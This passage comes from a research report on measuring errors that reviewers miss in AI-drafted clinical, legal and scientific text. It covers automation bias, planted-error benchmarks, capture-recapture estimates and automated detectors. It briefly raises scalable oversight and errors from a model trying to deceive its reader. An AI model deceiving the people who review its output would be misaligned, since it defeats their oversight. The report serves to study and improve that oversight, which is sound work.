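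Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they judged the two equally free of confabulations (invented or wrong statements). They preferred the human version in 52 comparisons, though only slightly in 43 of those, and the AI version in 19. The AI versions were more complete, and the two kinds scored about equally overall.

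The difference may arise because the AI drafts started with more false statements, or because the residents removed a smaller share of them. Nobody counted the false statements before editing, so we can't tell which matters more. The residents rewrote 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts, compared with 44.8% in the human summaries. This doesn't show that they were careless, because a better-written draft needs less rewriting.

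Some of the errors arose because the models used in late 2023 couldn't take in a long record. The system summarised summaries instead, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround, and Small and colleagues report that the drafts now link statements to the notes they came from. The study is therefore better evidence about hurried editing than about the accuracy of current systems.

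### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the case calls for. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Complacency is a related tendency to monitor a system less closely because it is usually right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both as results of how people divide their attention. A doctor with fifty messages to answer has to save effort somewhere, and an obvious way is to spend less time checking a tool that has been right all morning.

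*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
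| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These drops somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions help radiologists avoid some mistakes they would otherwise make. Accuracy without any suggestion probably lies between the two columns.

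*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants had all been trained to use AI. Both groups could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with error-free advice. The participants were free to ignore the advice, and their training didn't protect them from the errors. But the trial compares bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct advice gave the other group.

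*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, because far more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But when a physician was right alone and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time.

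Physicians were much more likely to follow the model's advice when it came with a citation. When the advice was wrong, they stuck to their own right answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one. They also accepted correct advice more often when it had a citation (77% compared with 34%), so the citation seems to have made them trust the advice more whether or not it was right. A citation persuades readers partly because they could check it, even if they don't. The result is consistent with the behaviour of the scientists at NASA, who hardly ever checked whether the citations were correct, though the cited and uncited answers may also have differed in other ways.

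Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. If the specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who didn't have them. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. So at least some physicians don't simply adopt a model's output, though the trial didn't measure whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

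Automation bias in the strict sense, meaning trust in machines, can't fully explain how AI drafts influence the experts who edit them. The residents who edited the hospital summaries and the radiation oncologists at Mass General Brigham didn't know which texts came from a machine, and the oncologists took 31% of the AI replies for human ones. Yet the oncologists' edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies they had written themselves. Any finished draft seems to influence the person who edits it, perhaps because people need a reason to change a sentence but not to leave it alone.

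Fluent writing might add to the effect. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that confident, well-written text makes people rely more on a model than on older systems, but found no direct test of this. A good test would give reviewers the same faulty draft and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it.

### Lawyers and translators

Evidence from law consists mostly of individual cases, because experiments rarely test how well lawyers proofread. One case from 2025 involved an error unusually close to a subtle semantic one. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, used Claude to format a citation in an expert's report. The article was real, and Claude gave the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm told the court that its manual check had missed this, along with some wording errors Claude had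 introduced into other citations.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the decisions would have exposed this. In the Anthropic case, the link led to a real article, so the checker also had to compare the title and authors in the citation with those of the article. These cases show that such errors get past lawyers, but they don't show how often, because courts hear only about the errors that somebody finds.

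Translators have more experience of this work than any other profession. In what they call post-editing, they correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Yamada (2019), in *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-Editing by Student Translators*, compared students' corrections of Google's neural system with corrections of its older statistical system. The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's errors. Yamada attributes this to the errors' resemblance to a human translator's, which makes them stand out less than the older system's broken phrases.

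This is some of the most direct evidence that better systems make errors that are harder to catch, although it comes from students and old systems. A translator who checks a draft against the original sentence by sentence is in a better position to catch errors than a doctor who checks a note against memory.

### Tortured phrases

Wrong terms sometimes get published even though almost any specialist would recognise them as wrong. In *Tortured Phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected odd expressions from published scientific papers, including "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "colossal information" for big data and "profound neural organization" for deep neural network. They suspected that the papers' authors had used paraphrasing software to hide copied text from plagiarism checks.

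The software had replaced the words in technical terms one by one with everyday synonyms. "Counterfeit" can mean "artificial" and "colossal" can mean "big", but the new phrases no longer name the same things as the old ones. These misleading synonyms are too crude to count as subtle semantic errors, because the phrases sound wrong to anyone who knows the field.

Cabanac and his colleagues nevertheless found them in hundreds of papers, including 31 in a single journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. It is more likely that nobody qualified read the papers carefully than that reviewers missed the phrases through partial matching. A computer scientist might read "average" for "median" without noticing, but would surely stop at "counterfeit consciousness". The publisher, Elsevier, later raised concerns about the peer review of some 400 papers in the journal's special issues.

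Experiments on detection normally ensure that participants at least open the document, but in ordinary work some reviewers approve a document after a glance or without reading it. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the documents they read but read only half the documents, they catch 30% of the errors overall.

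## How can one measure errors that reviewers do not see?

Researchers usually score a reviewer, human or machine, against expert labels. If the experts missed an error, the labels count that passage as correct, so a reviewer who also misses it loses no points. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 100 errors and the experts find 60. A program that flags exactly those 60 gets a perfect score, although it missed 40 errors. A better program that also flags 20 of the other 40 appears to have raised 20 false alarms.

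*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) contains a small example. A human evaluator found four errors in how research papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those four and three others that the evaluator had missed. If the evaluator's list is the reference, GPT-5 detected 25% of the errors, and its three other correct finds count as false alarms. GPT-5 and the evaluator each detected 57% when all seven errors are counted.

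Throwing out doubtful labels can also inflate scores. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes five datasets of correct and flawed answers to hard questions. For one of them, clinicians judged GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions and gave their own. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues left these questions out of their evaluation because either the official answer or both clinicians may have been wrong.

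One clinician agreed with the official answer on 52% of the 319 questions. The filter kept 222 questions, including all the ones on which that clinician agreed, so the clinician's score on the reduced set is about 75%. The filter is a reasonable precaution, but it removes hard questions along with bad ones.

### Planting errors

Researchers who plant the errors themselves know what a reviewer should find. Zhu and colleagues did this for nine kinds of error in Chinese financial texts, with 200 texts for each kind. One kind, "terminology confusion", closely matches what this report calls a misleading synonym. The procedure had four steps:

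1. A language model received a text and an instruction to replace one to three technical terms with terms that are close in meaning but differ in definition, scope or level of generality.
2. The replacements had to be in different sentences and look natural, but a specialist had to be able to recognise them as wrong. The rest of the text was to stay the same, if possible word for word.
3. The model returned the altered text with a list of the original terms, their replacements and the reason each replacement was wrong.
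4. Two financial experts checked every text independently. They removed changes that were too obvious, such as spelling mistakes, and changes so obscure that the experts couldn't agree on them.

Zhu and colleagues report that the two experts gave the same verdict, valid or invalid, on 96% of the 4,800 items in the whole collection, which also covers other tasks. Each expert accepted more than nine items in ten, so they would have agreed on 86% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75.

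The last step probably makes the test easier. If specialists can't agree that a term is wrong even when someone points it out, a reviewer is unlikely to notice it unprompted. Recchia and colleagues instead selected for harder errors. They had GPT-4 plant subtle bugs in computer programs, then kept 325 programs in which the same model failed to find the bug. A detection rate therefore depends on how the researchers chose the errors, and it is most useful for comparing reviewers who saw the same ones.

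Reviewers also shouldn't know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 the true number raised its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for reporting the right errors stayed at 0.20.

People may react to such hints too. After 149 of the 319 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of this set correctly. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of questions before hearing this and 58% afterward. Agreement among the other clinicians stayed at 54%.

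Ideally, planted errors would also be as rare as natural ones, because readers miss a larger share of rare errors. But with one planted error per 50 texts, a reviewer would have to read 5,000 texts to encounter 100 of them.

### Sensitivity and willingness to object

To separate a reader's sensitivity from a bias toward objecting, psychologists use

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

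The formula assumes that a reader feels some degree of suspicion about each passage and objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong passages arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, and d′ is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong passages from correct ones. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but doesn't change d′ as long as suspicion is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for wrong and correct passages.

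Recchia and colleagues report that a single clinician who judged GPT-4's answers to the 222 remaining medical questions rejected 71 of the 160 flawed answers and 5 of the 62 correct ones. The table compares these results with estimates for the first of the two doctors who checked clinical notes for Ben Abacha and colleagues. The middle row shows what the clinician's d′ would imply if the clinician had objected as readily as the doctor.

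| Reader | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, exam answers | 44% | 8% | −0.14 − (−1.40) | 1.26 |
| Same clinician with a lower threshold (hypothetical) | 69% | 22% | 0.49 − (−0.77) | 1.26 |
| Doctor, clinical notes | 81% | 22% | 0.88 − (−0.77) | 1.65 |

The two real readers' detection rates differ by 37 points, but about 25 of those points could come from the clinician's reluctance to object. The remaining gap doesn't show that the doctor was better, because d′ also depends on how hard the errors are, and the two sets of errors were different.

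Plain accuracy would be misleading here too. The clinician judged 58% of the answers correctly, but rejecting every answer unread would have scored 72%, with a d′ of 0. (Strictly, z is infinite at 100%, so analysts adjust such extreme rates slightly before they use the formula.)

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planted errors often contradict something else in the text, so a careful reader can find them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in scientific manuscripts. One error changed "a 2.25× speed-up" in the abstract or introduction to "a 2.5× speed-up", while the results still gave 2.25. Another changed the claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to say that it "consistently surpasses all prior methods", which the results didn't support.

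A model may repeat its own error consistently through a whole document, so that no other passage contradicts it. Planted errors are probably easier to find in this respect. But natural errors may also come in clusters, and a reader who finds one obvious mistake may read the rest more suspiciously. A reader has no such reason for suspicion when a single error is planted in an otherwise sound text.

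Zhu and colleagues based their error types on mistakes that experts had found in real model output. The types are therefore realistic, but a planted error may still be easier to find than a natural one of the same type. This approach also leaves out any type of error that the experts didn't notice.

Recchia and colleagues put more work into making errors subtle. For science questions, GPT-4 drafted 198 flawed solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, revised 165 of them to make the error more likely to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. But each solution had to end in a wrong answer, so a reader who can work out the right answer has an obvious reason to look for the mistake.

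Results from the programming questions suggest that this matters. Programmers read arguments about whether a program worked and described the faults in them. One programmer's description of the fault matched the reference in 60% of cases when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but in 26% when it reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. Many subtle semantic errors are of the second kind, since a report can draw a sensible conclusion and still misstate a dose or a date.

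*FindTheFlaws* is useful partly because it includes natural errors as well as planted ones. For example, GPT-4 itself made all the errors in the flawed medical answers. For most of the errors, experts also recorded the location or what is wrong, so one can check whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues built the datasets for research on scalable oversight, which is the study of methods that help people judge AI output they couldn't reliably judge unaided. They acknowledge that planted errors are partly artificial and may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its reader.

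The natural and planted errors in *FindTheFlaws* mostly concern different subjects, so the datasets can't show directly which kind is harder to find. A better test would give the same reviewers both kinds of error in the same kind of document.

### Two independent reviewers

In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya showed how to estimate how many errors two proofreaders have both missed, without planting errors in the text. Suppose proofreader A finds 20 errors and proofreader B finds 15, including 10 that A also found.

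| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| **A found** | 10 | 10 |
| **A missed** | 5 | unknown |

Reviewer B found 10 of the 20 errors that reviewer A found, or half. If B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it, B must have found about half of all the errors. B found 15 errors in all, so there are about 30 in total. Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain that neither found.

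In general, if A finds a errors, B finds b and both find c, the estimated total is

a × b ÷ c = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

If one proofreader finds a errors, a second finds b, and c of those errors are on both lists, Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* estimates the number that both missed as (a − c)(b − c) ÷ c. With a = 20, b = 15 and c = 10, that is 10 × 5 ÷ 10 = 5. The estimate doesn't require knowing how skilled the proofreaders are (Futility Closet, *Best Laid Plans*, 2015). Two long lists with few errors in common suggest that many more remain.

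The method is older than Pólya's article. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch again.

The estimate is unreliable when the reviewers share few finds, and undefined when they share none. A correction by the statistician Chapman avoids the division by zero:

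(a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5.

The usual formula puts the estimate's standard error at about 3.4, so the true total in this example could easily be anywhere from 25 to 36. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that the estimate becomes accurate as the number of errors grows, provided the readers are independent. His guarantee is very cautious. For readers as good as A and B, it requires more than 21,000 errors to ensure an estimate within 20% of the truth at least 95% of the time.

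Estimates from small counts are unstable. GPT-5 and the human evaluator of the cancer papers each found four errors and had one in common, so the estimated total is 16, including nine that neither found. With two in common, the estimate would have been eight.

### Shared blind spots

The estimate assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently, and this assumption is its weak point when errors are subtle. An error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other too, so they tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

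Suppose a set of reports contains 100 easy errors and 100 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Within each group of errors, whether one reviewer finds an error is independent of whether another does.

| Errors | Present | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Missed by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 4 | 100 |
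| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 64 | 100 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 68 | 147 |

The reviewers have found 132 different errors and missed 68, of which 64 are subtle. Applying the formula to all the errors at once gives a total of 147, which would mean they had missed only 15.

*The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) recommends sorting errors into types of similar difficulty and treating each type separately. The bottom row does this and gives the right total of 200, but the estimate for subtle errors depends on only four shared finds. Sorting cannot help with a kind of error that neither reviewer ever notices, because such errors appear on neither list.

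Tierney also calculated how badly things can go when the same text is read several times and the reader assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In one case, the average detection rate is 90%, but the rate varies from error to error. After two readings, twice as many errors remain as the assumption predicts, and after four readings, 22 times as many. (Tierney gives the standard deviation of the rate as 5 points, but the parameters in the table imply about 10.)

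Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found that the estimates were generally too low, and rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. It recommends a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated 48 situations for teams of two and found that Chapman's version gave the best basis for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

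Estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* (2008) reports that estimates of natural defects in real requirements documents were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Overestimates may occur because reviewers look for different things, which reduces the overlap, or because they report false alarms. If five of the errors that only A reported in the first example were false alarms, the estimate should have been 15 × 15 ÷ 10 = 22.5 instead of 30.

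The choice of the two reviewers therefore matters. Two specialists with the same training may both accept "average" for "median", and two language models may also share weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* found that different models tended to name the same limitations of a paper, whereas different experts generally named different ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly commented on different paragraphs. Pairing a person with a model should reveal more errors, but the small overlap between their findings may make the estimated total number of errors too high.

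### Agreement on which words are wrong

Reviewers have to agree on what counts as an error and where it is before anyone can count the errors that more than one of them found. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) found very little agreement among 124 crowd workers who marked false, misleading or unsupported phrases in short model-written hotel summaries, with two workers marking each summary.

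The researchers measured agreement between groups of workers with the F1 score, which is 0 if their marks never overlap and 1 if they match completely. The score was 0.28 for shorter hotel descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones. When a match also required the same type of error, the scores fell to 0.11 and 0.20.

Many of the marks were wrong. Specialists at the travel company trivago checked 60 of them and found no error in 32. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a detail in the hotel's description, they marked it as an error. With careless marks like these, Pólya's formula would give a falsely high estimate of the number of hidden errors.

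Experts agree much better, but not completely. For another part of *FindTheFlaws*, two doctors independently reviewed nearly all of 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery. Both objected to 598 sentences, only one to 479, and neither to 1,306. This gives an F1 score of 0.71, although it is easier to agree on a sentence than on a phrase.

Recchia and colleagues labelled the 479 sentences "ambiguous" and excluded them from their tests. That makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the errors that one expert can miss.

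Some of the 1,306 sentences that both doctors accepted may still be wrong. If every objection was justified and the doctors worked independently, Pólya's formula gives at most 96 errors in these sentences, or 7%. The number would be lower if some objections were mistaken, and higher if the doctors tended to miss the same errors.

### Checks that don't depend on reading

One can measure some errors without relying on anyone to notice them. A program can calculate the average salary from the payroll document, 80,000, and compare it with the summary's 40,000. The program must calculate the quantity the summary names, in this case the average. If it only checks that 40,000 appears somewhere in the source, it will miss the error just as a hurried reviewer would.

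Zhu and colleagues used this approach for another part of their test. They took figures from a database of more than 3.5 million stock-market records and had a program calculate the right answers with fixed formulas. One formula defines core profit margin as profit from the core business divided by revenue. Suppose a company has revenue of 200 million, core profit of 20 million and another 10 million in profit from selling a building. A draft that mistakenly uses total profit will give a core profit margin of 15%. Comparing it with the program's answer of 10% reveals the error, even if every reviewer finds 15% plausible.

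Researchers can test computer programs by running them. Recchia and colleagues confirmed each planted bug by checking that the program failed at least one existing test. Two programmers then judged each solution by reading it and writing their own test cases. They disagreed with each other or with the original label on 32 of about 650 problems, and a computer science lecturer made the final decision in those cases.

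Later events can also reveal errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used errors in scientific papers that the papers' own authors had described, so the reference list didn't depend on what peer reviewers had noticed. But authors may not have listed every flaw. If a model reports a different problem, one can't tell from the list whether the model is wrong, and the paper notes that it has no gold standard for false alarms.

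These checks cover only part of a text. A database can show whether a profit margin is correct, but not whether a contract should have used "may" or "shall". Records can also contain mistakes, and some errors never have a visible consequence. Independent checks are therefore most useful for testing the other methods. If recalculation shows that reviewers missed 40% of the wrong figures in a set of reports, but they missed only 20% of the planted ones, the planted errors were too easy to find.

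### From detection rate to escape rate

An estimate of the detection rate also gives the escape rate, which is the error frequency × (1 − detection rate). If 5% of texts contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of them, the escape rate is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%. If a better model made errors in only 1% of texts and reviewers caught only half of them, the escape rate would still fall to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%.

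Some organisations review only the answers that a program considers risky. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

error frequency × (1 − share of errors selected for review) ÷ (1 − share of answers reviewed).

If 5% of answers are wrong and a program sends 20% of all answers to review, including 60% of the wrong ones, the error rate among the unreviewed answers is 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the same program would leave an error rate of 0.5% without selecting any better. This rate is therefore not a fair way to compare programs tested on different material.

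In practice, the error frequency is usually unknown as well. An organisation knows only the share of texts in which reviewers found an error, and has to estimate the rest:

escape rate = share of texts with an error found × (1 − detection rate) ÷ detection rate.

Suppose reviewers find real errors in 3.5% of texts and catch 70% of planted errors. The estimated escape rate is 3.5% × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.5%. If real errors are harder to find than planted ones and reviewers catch only 40% of them, the escape rate is 3.5% × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 5.25%. Overestimating the detection rate makes the estimated escape rate too low, because errors seem both rarer and easier to catch than they are.

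Chance adds further uncertainty when there are few planted errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 46% to 88%, and the estimated escape rate ranges from 0.5% to 4.2%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range for the escape rate narrows to between 1.1% and 2.0%. Planting more errors doesn't help if the planted ones are easier to find than natural ones.

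## Can automatic checks catch what readers miss?

Automatic checks catch some errors that readers miss, but the simplest ones measure how similar two texts are, and a subtle semantic error hardly changes the similarity. Language models are better judges, although they also miss many errors and flag correct text as wrong. A calculation or a formal proof can settle a claim conclusively if someone has translated the claim correctly.

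### Counting shared words

The simplest check counts the words that two texts have in common. In ROUGE-1, a widely used version, the score is usually

2 × number of shared words ÷ total number of words in both texts.

The table compares three sentences with the line "The median salary is 40,000" from the payroll example.

| Sentence | Shared words | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average salary is 40,000 | 4 | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | No |
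| The middle salary is 40,000 | 4 | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | Yes |
| The third-highest of five salaries is 40,000 | 3 | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% | Yes |

The false sentence scores as well on word overlap as one true sentence and better than the other. In a 100-word text, one wrong word leaves the score at 99%. Word overlap can show that a summary ignores most of a document, but it's nearly useless for catching misleading synonyms.

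### Comparing embeddings

A sentence encoder is a program that represents a whole text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, much as word2vec does for a single word. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is at most 1. "The car broke down" and "My automobile stopped working" would have a high cosine similarity, although they share no words.

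Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, explains why this doesn't help with a wrong word that fits. Training pulls together texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are therefore about equally close to a question about the capital of Australia. "Median" and "average" should end up close together for the same reason.

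Marín tested whether an answer's closeness to its question is a sign of truth, using TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that each come with a true answer and a popular misconception. A randomly chosen true answer was closer to its question than a randomly chosen false one only 36.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

A classifier trained on the embeddings did better, at 73%. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more cautious than the false ones. A detector that relies on this difference would fail on a false answer written in a cautious style.

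### Tests that are too easy

A detector can score perfectly on one set of errors and fail completely on another. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, built a detector that combined three measures:

- how far the answer's embedding is from the source document's
- how strongly the document implies each sentence of the answer
- how many of the answer's words have no similar word in the document

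Sinha scored a set of known errors and chose a threshold that about 95% of them exceeded. This left open how many correct answers would also exceed it.

| Test set | Origin of the errors | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by several language models | 94.5% | 88% |
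| WikiBio | Errors by GPT-3 in short biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

On HaluEval, the detector did no better than flagging every answer. Even when it had to catch only 80% of the errors, it falsely flagged 90% of the correct answers. The WikiBio figure is weak evidence because 92% of the 238 texts contained errors, leaving only about 19 correct ones to test for false alarms.

A swapped answer is usually about something else, so its embedding is far from the document's. Sinha examined 30 HaluEval examples by hand and found that 87% of the errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, such as a claim attributed to the wrong person or stated too broadly. These errors are much closer than swapped answers to the ones people miss.

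Marín separated HaluEval's true and false answers fairly well with embeddings alone. A randomly chosen true answer ranked above a randomly chosen false one 94% of the time. Sinha's conclusion that embeddings can't provide the information needed to detect such errors therefore goes too far for HaluEval. Marín measured the distance from the answer to the question, while Sinha measured the distance from the answer to the document. HaluEval's false answers must differ from the true ones in some way that only the comparison with the question detects.

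Marín therefore tested whether this success carries over to other errors. One person without specialist knowledge answered, from memory, 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. Marín paired this person's false answers with correct ones of similar length, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions. Marín measured how often the correct answer in each pair was closer to the question, where guessing would give 50%.

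| False answers | Pairs judged correctly, across four encoders |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% |
| Written by a person from memory | 69–78% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% |

Scores on HaluEval clearly don't carry over. Marín suspects that models leave recognisable traces when told to write something false. But the instruction alone can't explain why HaluEval is easier, because Claude had the same kind of instruction and its false answers were about as hard to detect as the person's.

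The detection rate also depended on how the false answer went wrong. It was 57% for questions whose answers follow a technical template and 88% for factual questions about how something works. In the first group, one false answer claimed that the database command GROUP BY divides a query among several computers, when it gathers rows that share a value. The false sentence has the same structure and much of the same vocabulary as a correct one. In the second group, a person who didn't know how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, which brings in vocabulary from another part of biology. All the false answers came from one person, so these figures are only a rough guide.

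Most of those answers contained several false statements. A report in which a single "median" has become "average" should be harder still.

### Asking whether the source implies the claim

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. It learns from pairs of sentences that people have labelled. In principle, this is the right test for subtle errors, because two sentences can be very similar without one implying the other. For example, "The median salary is 40,000" doesn't imply "the average salary is 40,000".

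Small entailment models are often wrong. In Sinha's test on HaluEval, using entailment alone flagged every correct answer as an error. Combining two entailment models worked better, catching 93% of the errors, but it still flagged 57% of the correct answers, which someone would then have to recheck.

Sinha's use of the method probably produces some false alarms, because the program looked for a single passage that implied the whole of each sentence. If one passage says that sales rose and another says that profits fell, a summary sentence that combines them is correct, but neither passage implies all of it.

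Marín's results for entailment look even worse. The model ranked the correct answer higher in only 57.5% of the 212 pairs, and on TruthfulQA it tended to rank the misconceptions higher. But it was given only the question and the answer, without a source. A question about tax law doesn't imply any particular rule, so an entailment model has little to check the answer against. These results are a good reason not to use entailment without a source, but they don't show how well it works with one.

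### Language models as judges

Another automatic check is to give a language model the source and the draft and ask whether they agree. Sinha did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the HaluEval answers. It caught 67% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7% of the correct answers. Sinha estimates that the embedding detector would have raised false alarms on about 78% of the correct answers at the same detection rate.

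A model judge can compare the parts of a claim with each other and with the source, whereas an embedding reduces the whole text to a single vector. But the judge in this test still missed a third of the errors, even though it had access to the document.

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at which false answers such judges miss. They had a model write false answers to 10,000 medical research questions, then asked three other models to pick the more accurate answer from each pair of true and false answers. They called a false answer "hard" if it fooled all three models and "easy" if it fooled only one.

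For each question, the team also collected 50 false answers and grouped those with the same meaning. Groups that fooled the models were slightly closer to the true answer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.715 compared with 0.696. They also shared more words with it (0.358 compared with 0.319 on ROUGE-1). Similarly, people in experiments miss more wrong words when those words are closely related to the right ones. The gap is small, though, so closeness explains only a little of why some false answers fool the models and others don't.

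Answers in the same group tended to have the same success or failure in fooling the judge models, even though they were worded differently. This suggests that the models responded mainly to an answer's meaning.

Pandit and colleagues then asked other models to judge answers one at a time. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

| GPT-4o's F1 score | Easy | Medium | Hard |
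|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| With the source | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Without the source, GPT-4o scored below 0.67 on hard answers, which is what a program that called every answer false would score if half the answers were false. GPT-4o's score was low partly because GPT-4o-mini, a closely related model, helped choose the hard answers. But the source helped at every level of difficulty, and it should help a human reviewer too.

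Allowing GPT-4o to answer "not sure" raised its overall score from 0.74 to 0.80, but it then gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers. That may be worthwhile if experts have time to check the rest.

### How well models check clinical notes

Medical notes are a harder test, because the judge has to find a wrong diagnosis or treatment without being told where to look. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *MedErrBench*, in English, Chinese and Arabic. They turned most of their exam questions into pairs of notes, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer, so guessing whether a note contains an error should be correct about 50% of the time. Clinicians reviewed the notes.

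Each pair of figures in the table shows how often the model gave the right verdict on a note and how often it also identified the right sentence.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 77.9% / 77.4% | 75.0% / 73.5% | 67.0% / 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% / 57.7% | 73.5% / 70.5% | 71.1% / 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% / 34.6% | 63.0% / 20.5% | 68.0% / 32.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 54.3% / 24.5% | 60.5% / 28.5% | 55.2% / 24.0% |

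The best English score is similar to the 72% and 80% that the two doctors scored on the MEDEC notes, although it comes from different notes. MedGemma's training on medical text didn't help much, perhaps because checking a note requires more than recalling facts.

GPT-4o scored 59.6%, but it identified the sentence with the error far less often, so its verdicts are much less useful than they first appear. A busy doctor who trusts them may change a sentence that was correct.

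A better prompt can help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on MEDEC. With instructions alone, the models missed many errors, especially unusual ones and those in notes full of abbreviations. With ten randomly chosen examples added, they found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

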